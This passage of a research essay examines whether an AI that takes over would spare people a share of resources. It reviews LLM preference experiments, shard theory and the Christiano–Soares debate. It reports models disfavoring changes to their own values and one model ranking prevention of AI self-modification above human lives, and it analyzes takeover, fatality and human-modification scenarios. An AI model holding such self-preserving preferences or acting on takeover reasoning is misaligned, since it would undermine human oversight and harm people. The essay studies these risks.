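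The test also could not detect a committee with vetoes. Models sometimes chose "A" whichever outcome carried that label. Mazeika and colleagues treated this as indifference, and averaging over both orders gave a much better fit. But an agent with incomplete preferences, such as a committee with vetoes, might behave the same way when it has to choose. One could tell the two apart by slightly improving one outcome and asking again. An indifferent agent would then choose the improved outcome, while an agent with incomplete preferences might not.

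Their results on quantity bear more directly on the human share. To find out how models trade off different goods, they fitted the utility of N units of a good with the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b.

The curve often fitted very closely, although the researchers dropped any good whose error exceeded a threshold. On this curve, going from 10 lives saved to 100 adds as much value as going from 100 to 1,000. If an AI valued resources for people and for computers this way and maximized the sum of the two values, each side's share would be proportional to its coefficient a.

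This is encouraging evidence that a weighted sum need not end in a corner solution, where one value gets all the resources, but the experiments were very different from a superintelligence dividing galaxies. The quantities were only numbers in a sentence, and the models had no actual resources to divide. The fits do not establish that a mixture of two goods is worth the sum of its parts. The curve may also reflect how models represent large numbers more than how much they care about the things being counted.

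*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (November 2026) provides evidence to the contrary. It estimates certainty equivalents, the guaranteed amounts that a model values as much as a gamble. A coin flip between saving 10 people and saving 1,000 is worth the same as saving 505 for certain if value rises linearly with lives saved, but only 100 if it rises logarithmically. Across several generations of models, choices were closer to the linear figure when the models reasoned before answering. The paper hypothesizes that newer models give steadier answers because they increasingly calculate expected utility.

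If reasoning makes an AI's values more nearly linear, it also makes corner solutions more likely, in which one value gets all the resources, at the expense of any minor value the AI places on people. But the models may have treated the questions as arithmetic, since a prompt that states the amount of good in numbers has a single calculable answer. When the models had to supply the values themselves, their choices remained unstable, and the prompts didn't settle whether to maximize the figure or hold back on moral or safety grounds. An AI dividing resources among its own values would also have to supply those values itself.

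The shape of the curve also seems to vary between developers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the raw score a network gives each option's label as a measure of utility. The models' choices were highly transitive, but their estimated attitudes to risk differed by nearly a factor of four between model families. For comparison, a fourfold increase in k, from 1/2 to 2, raises the human share under a weighted sum from 1.2 to 25 percent at a weight of a tenth. The researchers also trained an open model to have a particular degree of risk aversion and recovered that degree from choices it had not seen in training, so developers might be able to set the curvature on purpose. The study leaves open whether such preferences persist when a model deliberates.

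### Dividing a budget

To test whether someone divides money consistently, economists offer them a series of budgets at different prices and look for contradictions, such as choosing bundle A when B was affordable and later choosing B when A was cheaper. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 such tasks about risk, time, social preferences and food. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, the model averaged above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than human subjects in similar experiments, though each task involved only two goods. In a later experiment, telling models to act as specialists, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made their choices much less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly concludes that language models look rational in some narrow areas and fragile in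 others.

Even with a perfect score, we could not tell how a model combines two values. According to the survey, Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices passes the test exactly when some utility function without increasing returns could have produced it. Choices that maximize a linear sum, a sum of logarithms or the Nash product all pass.

Changing prices would distinguish an agent that maximizes a linear sum from one that maximizes a sum of logarithms. If the price of one good doubles, the agent with a linear sum either keeps all its money where it was or moves all of it to the other good. The agent with a sum of logarithms still spends the same fraction of its budget on each good, so it buys half as much of the expensive one. A Nash bargainer with a fallback of zero does the same. Researchers could run this test on current models by making one good a benefit to people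 and the other something the model seems to want for itself, although a hypothetical split would not show what a model would do with real resources.

### The same payoffs in a different setting

Mazeika and colleagues found that their fitted utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions, altered the punctuation or put long software logs before the questions, all of which left the model's task the same. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task by asking five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each model could reason in the writing setting before it chose, and they compared its choices with its answers to the same question without a writing task. The 50 outcomes included saving lives in different regions, money, animals, more computing power for AIs, and protecting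 an AI from shutdown or changes to its values.

The overall order of the outcomes stayed almost the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but about 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings. The relative value of two outcomes was typically about 2.5 times as high in one setting as in another, and the amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life nearly doubled. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a death in six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

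The effect of a shift this size depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose the human term has a tenth of the total weight in the least favorable setting, and its weight relative to the other values is 2.5 times as large in the most favorable one. Even then the other values outweigh it by 3.6 to 1, so a linear sum gives people nothing in either setting. Under a sum of logarithms or a bargain, people's share rises from 10 to about 22 percent. If the two weights started nearly equal, the same shift could take a linear sum from giving people nothing to giving them everything.

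These results fit a sum whose weights change with the context, which is the simplest way to model shards. They do not fit a system with entirely separate values in each context, because the broad order was so stable. Trhlik and colleagues also leave open the possibility that a model writing for Reddit is guessing what its readers expect, without any change in its own preferences. A superintelligence deciding how to use a distant galaxy would have no readers whose expectations it could guess.

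The effect persisted in more capable models. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, was the least sensitive to the setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the result counts against assuming that an AI's values become independent of context as it becomes more capable.

Some models choose much more consistently than others. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave 30 models choices between short-term and long-term benefits under eight descriptions of the situation. Across these descriptions, the proportion of long-term choices varied by more than 20 percentage points in some models and barely changed in others. Several models also reversed their answers when the two options swapped places, especially for delays of one to five years. Sensitivity to order is weak evidence of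 competing values, so a test for shards has to rule it out first. Trhlik and colleagues did so by presenting every pair in both orders.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found even larger departures from a single utility function. Six models estimated numerically how much a user would value various flights, apartments and hotels, and none of the models gave answers that a single function could reproduce. But the models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the inconsistency may come from poor estimates.

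Zhou and Ackerman measured models' effort on a real task, in writing competitions. Models did not write better when their work might fund an outcome they ranked highly, but they wrote worse when it might fund something plainly harmful. Even with outright refusals removed, blind judges preferred the piece written for a harmful cause over one with no cause attached only 40.5 percent of the time. The researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose. So an aversion that training had tied to recognizable cues affected behavior, while a consistent ranking of lives saved did not. Shard theory would predict this, though the experiment did not compare the two kinds of motive directly.

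### How far character training reaches

Developers try to give their models a stable character, which would include a concern for people. Anthropic has published mixed results on this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models in several ways and then looked for misbehavior in very different situations. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. In December of that year, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change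 its behavior only in narrow contexts.

If an AI's values were shards, the narrow result would be the dangerous one, because a concern for people that was active only in situations like those of its training would affect few decisions about mines and power plants on other worlds. The success of the advice training suggests that how widely the concern applies depends on how a model acquires it. However, neither result measures how much a model would give up for people, and a model that avoids misbehavior may still put little weight on human welfare.

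Training also affects a model's preferences about its future values. Mazeika and colleagues described to models futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models had a stronger preference against the reversals that would change their preferences most. The researchers stress that this does not mean current models actively resist changes to their values. A reflective AI with the same attitude would protect its strongest values most and a weak concern for people less. But the attitude may depend on the setting, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings of self-modification did.

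No experiment described here let a model rewrite its own decision procedure. A more direct test would train two values of known strength into a model, have it divide resources between them, and then let it propose changes to its own training. If it proposed to replace a steady split with giving everything to one value, that would support the argument that bargains break down on reflection. If it kept the split, that would be weaker evidence against the argument, because a current model might not notice reasons that would persuade a superintelligence.

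### Keeping several needs in balance

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can pursue two goals at once for a long time. They used two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and ran each test ten times per model, with 100 steps per run. The models saw a separate reward for each goal but no total.

In one test, a model could gather up to ten units per step and divide them between two goals. The reward for each goal grew with the logarithm of the total gathered for it, and a penalty discouraged imbalance. The sum of these rewards and their Nash product are both highest when the totals stay close together, but both models tested tended to end up pursuing only one goal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with nearly even splits, but from the eleventh step it put all ten units into the first goal every time. The final totals were 1,076 and 154. The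 last ten units added about 0.9 to the first goal's reward and brought a penalty of 460. They would have added about 6.3 to the second goal's reward.

In another test, the models had to keep two quantities near a target of 100, as an animal keeps its temperature steady. Too much was as bad as too little. In several runs, GPT-4o mini managed this for a while and then let one quantity grow without limit. In the worst run shown, that quantity ended almost 11,000 above its target, while the model kept the other close to its target. Both models largely succeeded when they had only one quantity to manage.

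An AI maximizing the rewards on offer would not have produced these runs, although they look like corner solutions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may teach models to add up rewards linearly, so that they habitually neglect one goal even where doing so scores badly. They also suggest that a model may copy its own recent actions, fall back on maximizing when unsure, or drift as a repetitive task goes on. Copying would explain how a slight lead for one goal grew into total neglect of another. If so, the model's own history is the context that determines which goal is active, which is closer to shard theory than to any consistent weighted sum.

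The evidence is limited because some runs succeeded throughout, and the researchers picked out failures by hand without reporting how often they occurred. An explicit reminder to balance the goals improved performance but did not prevent every failure. A superintelligence would notice a penalty of 460, so the study is more useful as a warning about how AIs might behave before they become superintelligent. If an AI lost its concern for people early on, a later agreement among its remaining values would not include that concern.

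Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose training models with rewards that have diminishing returns, so that balancing objectives is the best strategy. They note that one well-known method of training assistants weighted helpfulness and harmlessness linearly. Their proposal would address the curvature of an AI's values, so it would help people even if the AI used a weighted sum without internal bargaining.

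### A maze with two goals

The evidence Turner cited for shards in a real network came from a system far simpler than a language model. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

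Mini and colleagues looked at 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the two. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4 percent of the time. A prediction based on three distances in the maze was right 82.4 percent of the time, so the choice was partly systematic. The network was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to get there. With the number of steps fixed, straight-line distance affects only how near the cheese looks. This fits the pattern that distinguishes shards, in which a change in the scene makes one goal more active even though the payoff stays the same.

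The researchers also found that eleven of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the position of the cheese. Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in one of these channels, often sent the network to a different place. Moving the cheese itself had a stronger effect than editing all eleven channels, which shows that other parts of the network also drew it to the cheese.

So a trained network can contain two goals, and its surroundings can determine which one prevails. But this network could not reflect, plan a division of resources or make an offer. Its two goals competed to control the next move, and in most mazes one won outright. That resembles the outcome for a shard that fails to reach an agreement. The result does not show whether a more capable system with the same two goals would reach one.

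### Agents that vote between moral theories

In an earlier experiment, *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) deliberately trained agents to act on two competing moral theories in small grid worlds. In one of its methods, "Nash voting", each theory has a budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and its votes are weighted by the agent's credence in it. The name refers to Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing only its own strategy. The method does not use the Nash bargaining product, and it produced very different results.

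In one of their worlds, a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people. The agent can push a large man in front of it, divert it towards two other people, or do nothing. The scores below are for a group of ten.

| | Utilitarian score | Rule-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is an obvious compromise. With equal weights, and with each theory's worst outcome as its fallback, diverting gives the two theories gains of 8 and 3, while each of the other options leaves one theory with no gain. Nash bargaining would therefore choose to divert. Under Nash voting, the agents never chose to divert, apart from minor artifacts. The agent for whichever theory had slightly more credence put its whole budget behind its favorite option and won. In a simpler version with two options, that agent won however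 much was at stake for the other theory.

The results were better when the theories had less information. When the agent faced two such dilemmas in a row, without knowing how many people the second would involve, each theory saved some votes for later and the stakes began to affect the outcome. When a theory was trained without information about which opponent it would face, the agents occasionally chose the compromise. This is discouraging for people, because a superintelligence that understood itself would know exactly how strong each of its values was. Its dominant values would have no reason to hold anything back unless some rule, such as a real lottery, gave the minor value a chance of winning.

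Ecoffet and Lehman's alternative, variance voting, rescales each theory's scores so that they vary equally widely, then maximizes a weighted sum. It chose to divert the trolley whenever the two credences were fairly close. So the weighted sum found the compromise that competing voters missed, as expected when a middle option is nearly as good as each side's first choice. But adding a "doomsday" button that both theories scored very low, and that the agent never pressed, changed its choice between the other options. The button widened the spread of the utilitarian scores more than that of the rule-based ones, so the rescaling reduced utilitarianism's influence on everything else.

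Because Ecoffet and Lehman wrote both the theories and the voting procedures, these agents show the effects of a rule a designer chose but cannot show which rule training would produce by itself.

### What people regard as a good compromise

An AI that learns from people might also pick up their ideas about fair division. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested whether people favor the sum or the Nash product. Participants in the United States imagined that a health department was choosing among three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one example, a proposal cuts the price of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and $1 for the third, while another cuts it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

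When the product and sum rules gave different answers, people clearly preferred the product. Of 216 answers based on the numbers alone, 116 matched the product and 37 matched the sum. With charts, between 145 and 165 answers matched the product and at most 38 matched the sum. The preference was just as clear when participants saw only a chart that represented the sum.

A sum of logarithms would favor the same proposals, so the result does not show that people think in terms of bargaining. Participants may instead have thought that $50 matters more to a group that would otherwise save $1 than to one that already saves $51. The question's request for the "best compromise" also invited an even division.

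GPT-4 favored the product even more strongly than people did. But in scenarios where both rules recommended the same proposal, it often did no better than guessing, so it probably was not applying either rule reliably. More capable models could well learn to recommend what people regard as fair, but recommending a compromise between groups of people is different from compromising with a minor value of one's own. Moore and colleagues suggest using their method to study conflicts within a person, such as someone who wants a burger but worries about animals. That would be closer to an AI that wants computers and cares a little about people, because the burger eater can also ignore the weaker concern.

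## Whether a share would reach real people

An AI could give a tenth of the universe to its human term without helping anyone alive today, because the term might measure something that only resembles human welfare. Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued about this in 2023 in the comments on Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano thought an AI might well care a little about people in a way they would recognize. Soares expected most small concerns for people to end up serving something else, though he wasn't sure his confidence went above 90 percent.

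### Why a little kindness might be common

Christiano started from how people treat weaker creatures. He thought people like the look of cows in a field but also care a little whether actual cows get what they want. He was confident that humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources on the wishes of whatever weak beings exist. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 percent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, which would make AIs at least a million times less kind than the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

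Christiano also argued that a messy mind has many chances to be kind. Suppose an AI has 1,000 small values, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one value is kind is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If the values are either all kind or all unkind, the probability is only one in a thousand. The argument therefore depends on how varied the AI's values are, as he recognized.

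Training would probably not remove such a small value, since spending a trillionth of an AI's resources on others hardly affects its performance. One counterargument that Christiano found compelling is that evolution shaped human kindness while people weren't smart enough to notice when it didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become more capable. He agreed that long training on tasks where kindness seriously hurt performance would eventually eliminate it.

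Yudkowsky had attributed human kindness to about ten accidents, such as the need to trade favors and the use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano thought this list supported his side. If ten separate causes each add a little kindness, other minds will probably have causes of their own, and a total of many contributions varies less than one that depends on a single lucky event. AIs, for example, learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and being kind to humans is usually a good strategy during training.

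In 2024, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* collected the exchange and reopened it. One commenter argued that the original debate should have focused on the AIs that developers will probably build first, rather than on all possible minds. Those AIs learn from human writing and are then trained to be helpful, which should make some concern for people more likely. Another commenter doubted that kind-looking output from a language model reflects a preference for being kind. Zhou and Ackerman's writing contests give this doubt some support, because the models' rankings of outcomes had no detectable effect on how well they wrote.

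If an AI has many small values, cruelty could be among them just as kindness could. A participant in the 2023 exchange asked why an AI with a tiny preference for protecting weak beings wouldn't also have a tiny preference for watching its enemies suffer. Christiano replied that he was only disputing the idea that an AI would be too indifferent to spare people. He found it entirely plausible that an AI would care about what happened to people in ways that conflicted with their wishes.

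A commenter on the 2024 post noted that people devote far more resources to eating animals than to protecting them. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) that the comparison may not apply to a superintelligence, because farm animals suffer as a side effect of processes that people find useful, while a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans. It would therefore lack one motive for mistreating them, but it could still have preferences about people for their own sake.

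### How a better alternative displaces people

Soares doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if he could instead spend it to satisfy them in a way that led the fish to grow wiser and learn the meaning of friendship. He guessed that people who met a young alien civilization would also teach it about friendship instead of granting its wishes. Even a value that needs only a millionth of an AI's resources can lose them to a slightly different use that the AI slightly prefers.

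This is a corner solution over the content of a value. Suppose the AI has already set aside a budget for human ends. It spends a fraction z on modified people and the rest on people as they are. If the human term gives existing people a score of 1 per unit of resources and modified people a score of 1.01, the total for the whole budget is

(1 − z) + 1.01z = 1 + 0.01z,

which is highest at z = 1. The budget is as large as before, but none of it goes to existing people. Giving the human term a larger weight would not help them, because that raises the value of both options by the same factor.

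Bargaining with the AI's other values would not secure a share for existing people either. If the human term has a weight of a tenth and every party has a fallback of zero, the human term gets a tenth of the resources, and all of it goes to modified people. Existing people get a share only if the human term places value on having both kinds of people, or if concern for existing people is a separate party with its own weight.

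| How the AI's concern for people is organized | Existing people's share | Modified people's share |
|---|---|---|
| One value, linear in both kinds | 0 | 10 percent |
| One value, scored by the square root of the two amounts multiplied together | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Two values, with weights of 0.01 and 0.09 | 1 percent | 9 percent |

The last row fits an argument Alex Turner made about AIs with many shards. He wrote that the more interests are represented in a bargain, the more likely it is that some of them match human ones. A bargain can protect a well-aimed value from related ones, but only if the AI keeps them separate. If it merges every concern involving people into one value before bargaining, it will spend the whole share according to the strongest one.

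The AI's other values might also favor changes to people. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with how people conserve nature. Even people who want to preserve nature might remove mosquitoes that kill children, or at least anesthetize animals that larvae eat alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to change people too.

Suppose people need few resources, the human term has a weight of one millionth, and a certain edit would halve the human score. Under a weighted sum, the AI would make the edit if doing so raised the other values' score by more than half a millionth. Under a Nash bargain with a fallback of zero, the threshold would be about 0.7 millionths, so the two rules protect people about equally badly.

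But if people use only a billionth of all resources, an edit that only saved resources could not add that much. The danger comes from values that concern people directly, such as a wish for human approval left over from training. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might rewire everyone's brain to approve of it, and he counts such unwanted changes as death. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates that motives to kill people, or to do something equivalent to killing them, add about a 4 percent chance of extinction if AIs take over. He keeps the figure low partly because he expects an AI that reflected on its values to drop such specific preferences about people now alive.

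Ownership would give better protection than a bargain over everything at once. If the human term controlled its own share, as each theory does in Lloyd's property-rights model, the other values would have to offer it something in return for an edit. However, the human term could still replace people without such an offer.

### Asking people what they want

Soares also worried that an AI could serve existing people and still ruin them, for instance by granting reckless wishes. Satisfying a baby's preferences is even harder, because it is unclear whether the baby should grow up. Soares accepted that an AI could work out what people would want it to do, but he doubted that it would care about that answer rather than one of the other things "satisfying preferences" could mean.

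Christiano thought this made helping sound much harder than it is. Most people who wanted to help some creatures would try another plan if the creatures hated the first one. An unreflective utilitarian might kill them for the greater good, but Christiano considered that unusual. Trying to respect someone's preferences ordinarily involves ideas such as autonomy and self-determination, and one can follow these well enough to avoid killing everybody without solving any deep philosophical problem.

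Soares answered that the creatures might welcome every step in a long series of changes and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, because their preferences are not very consistent. Teenagers with a foolish philosophy might commit to it permanently if they had the power. To avoid this, he thought, the helper would have to work out what the creatures would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He thought AIs were much less likely to care about this than about satisfying preferences in some sense.

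Another participant asked why a cautious helper wouldn't leave the creatures alone. Nesov similarly suggested strict non-intervention as a first approximation to kindness. This would avoid most of the outcomes in Soares's examples, but the AI would also have to keep its own industry from making Earth uninhabitable, so good intentions towards the people there would not be enough.

Consultation may work among humans partly because the people receiving help can object and make trouble. A commenter on the 2024 post argued that human caring improved over thousands of years as victims of bad care pushed back against it. A medieval person with a superintelligence's power would probably have made their loved ones miserable. People could not push back against a superintelligence, so the commenter expected it to care about them roughly as people care about animals or cultures, which they feel free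 to rearrange. An AI could still learn the results of that history from books, as people do today, but it would have to want to apply them when nobody could push back.

The exchange led Soares to think it somewhat more likely that an AI with more or less random goals would keep existing people alive and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He put the chance at one in a thousand or more, but had not decided how much more. He also considered noting in his writing that "everyone dies" did not rule out an AI later running a copy of someone's brain. Christiano thought this distinction mattered if an AI would spend only a trillionth of its resources on people, but that at a billionth no one would need to die in the first place.

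### What kindness might become

Christiano's helper has a stable idea of whom to help. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum that hosted the exchange, expected this idea to break down as an AI grew more powerful and thought more carefully. Shards may not survive reflection at all, but Habryka worried that kindness could survive and come to mean something else. He suspected that after enough thought, he himself would give no special consideration to beings that were alive in 2022 over others that could exist.

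Habryka compared the situation to someone from a pre-modern society who hears about the future and asks why its people do nothing for the gods in the sky. People today neglect the gods because they no longer think the word refers to anything, not because they decided to be cruel. A superintelligence might similarly conclude that "agent", "existing" and "preference" were confused ideas, and direct its kindness at whatever replaced them. If it still cared about something humanlike, that might be an idealized human that no living person resembled. For a language model, he speculated, the ideal could be a mind much better than any person at producing internet text.

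Christiano replied that this was a prediction about what people would do if they thought for a very long time. He did not believe that humanity would discard 99 percent of its kindness towards existing beings. Greenblatt also found it implausible that most people, on reflection, would want to kill others who wished to go on living. He added that many agents will make trades or binding promises before they finish reflecting, so a preference that they would later have dropped could still affect the outcome.

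Another participant argued that an AI with any kindness would steer its own reflection towards something recognizably kind, because it would refuse a process that it expected to end in horror. Habryka answered that the process need not seem horrifying to the AI. He gave the example of some effective altruists who had reasoned their way to the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, by a path that looked horrifying to him but not to them.

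So an AI can guard against a change it recognizes as a betrayal of its values, but not against one it regards as an improvement. A term for particular people is therefore safer than one for kindness in general, because "keep these eight billion people alive, as they wish" leaves less to reinterpret than "be kind". An AI could still interpret "alive" and "wish" in surprising ways.

### Partly humanlike values

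In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguished between an AI that has some humanlike values and one that has all human values at a low weight. An AI of the first kind might have something like curiosity and something like a wish to conserve things, yet no value that flourishing people would satisfy best. Its human term would then have a weight of zero, so people would get nothing under either a weighted sum or internal bargaining.

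Yudkowsky and Soares's most extreme example is an AI that has every human value except a taste for novelty. It might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect this to happen, since anyone able to build such an AI could probably give it the missing value too, but they use it to show how much one omission could matter. Suppose a good life has ten ingredients, and an AI supplies nine of them in full and none of the tenth. People get 90 percent of the possible value if the ingredients add up, but none of it if they multiply.

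Besides the unlimited wishes and the paradise for nematodes, they list other ways in which an AI that cared a little about people could give them a bad future:

- It could govern them forever by the moral standards of the 2020s, however much wiser they became.
- It could satisfy their wishes for revenge as readily as their wishes for love.
- It could let them develop, but push them towards its own strange tastes.
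- It could move them into a simulation and leave them there, where the first to master the system would become permanent dictators.

People survive in all four of these futures, at least as digital copies, so the list is better evidence against a good future than against survival. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly expect, though, that no AI would take this path at all.

Joe Carlsmith responds to their book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. He thinks the concern is real but is less worried than they are, because people don't need to build AIs whose long-term goals would stay good under extreme optimization. He mainly means AIs of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research. This approach could keep an AI with a flawed human term from ever controlling the universe, but it would not make the term any safer in a superintelligence that did gain control.

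In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares had earlier considered what would follow if he were wrong about how hard kindness is to instill. He writes that verifiably caring about others is an advantage in human society because people can often detect those who only pretend. If developers could easily give AIs similar caring, an AI might cooperate with people and not object when they used a sizable portion of the stars, even if it didn't share human tastes in art or humor. Soares and Christiano can therefore agree that the right kind of caring would be enough, but they disagree about how often training would produce it.

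### Whether competition would wear kindness away

A small value could also disappear after training, as AIs build other AIs. A commenter on the 2024 post expected the AIs best at seizing resources to spread, along with whatever values helped them do so, which would not include caring about humans. For a small amount of concern to keep people alive, some of the early AIs must have it, and AIs must learn to coordinate before many generations of competition have passed.

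How fast selection removes a small amount of kindness depends on how many resources it takes to act on it. Suppose one line of AIs uses a fraction c of its resources on people in each generation, while an otherwise identical line uses none. After n generations, the kind line is (1 − c)ⁿ times as large as the other. If c is a billionth, the kind line takes almost 700 million generations to fall to half the other's size. If c is 1 percent, it falls to 37 percent after 100 generations and to about 0.004 percent after 1,000. Christiano's claim that selection hardly affects tiny amounts of kindness is correct as long as sparing people takes few resources. The claim might not hold in a race for control, where a short delay could be decisive.

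Another commenter replied that selection need not act on ultimate goals. An AI that wanted to help people eventually could first do whatever kept it in power, and so compete as well as an AI that wanted only power. The original commenter agreed that patience and good strategy could substitute for ruthless values, but expected early AIs to be as short-sighted and inconsistent as people. That would give selection time to act on their values first.

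A patient AI could win the race with its concern for humanity intact, but everyone might have died by then. It might then create new humans, which would satisfy a term in its values that counts human lives but not one for the people who were alive at the start. The commenter who defended patient AIs was fairly optimistic, however, that AIs would coordinate before their industry boiled the oceans.

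A third commenter suggested that coordination might even hurt, because uncoordinated AIs could keep traces of kindness that nothing had selected against, while AIs that agreed on a joint set of values might remove them. Greenblatt added that an AI might never act on a very small value. Human organizations do badly at tiny priorities that take few resources but are unrelated to their main work, and he thought it plausible but unlikely that a superintelligence would have the same failing.

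### A small share of a very large universe

Even if an AI keeps a small, well-aimed concern for people, they might receive only a tiny part of what they could have had. Nesov thinks this is a likely result of the current course of AI development. He expects that a superintelligence that cared slightly about humanity would look after people about as well as the matter allotted to them allowed, since providing expertise would require almost no resources. People could live very well, but they could never grow to match the AIs in charge, and in the very distant future their small stock of energy would run out before the AIs' did.

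Nesov estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, a fifth of Forethought's figure. A billionth of Nesov's figure is four galaxies, or roughly 400 billion stars. But if an AI gave up a billionth of its resources by delaying its expansion, the delay would not give those galaxies to anyone, and people might keep only one planet and the light of one star.

Wei Dai thinks that leaving human values only a small share could itself be an existential catastrophe, because the universe would then contain much less value than it could have. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say it would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale if humanity ruined all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe, even if some happy people lived on in a terrarium.

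The size of the loss depends on how value grows with resources. If value grows linearly, four galaxies out of 4 billion provide a billionth of the possible value. If it grows with the logarithm of the number of stars, counting a single star as zero, four galaxies provide more than half. For someone who cares only about the people alive today, four galaxies provide all of it.

The loss also depends on what the AI does with the rest. Christiano described a view on which an AI's strange projects could be as worthwhile as humanity's own, because similar selection processes produced both sets of desires. On that view, the other galaxies might hold a great deal of value that people would not recognize. If they hold none, and human value grows linearly with resources, Wei Dai's objection applies even to the generous bargain in the running example. Nine tenths of the universe's potential value would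 be lost even though people would receive a tenth of everything.
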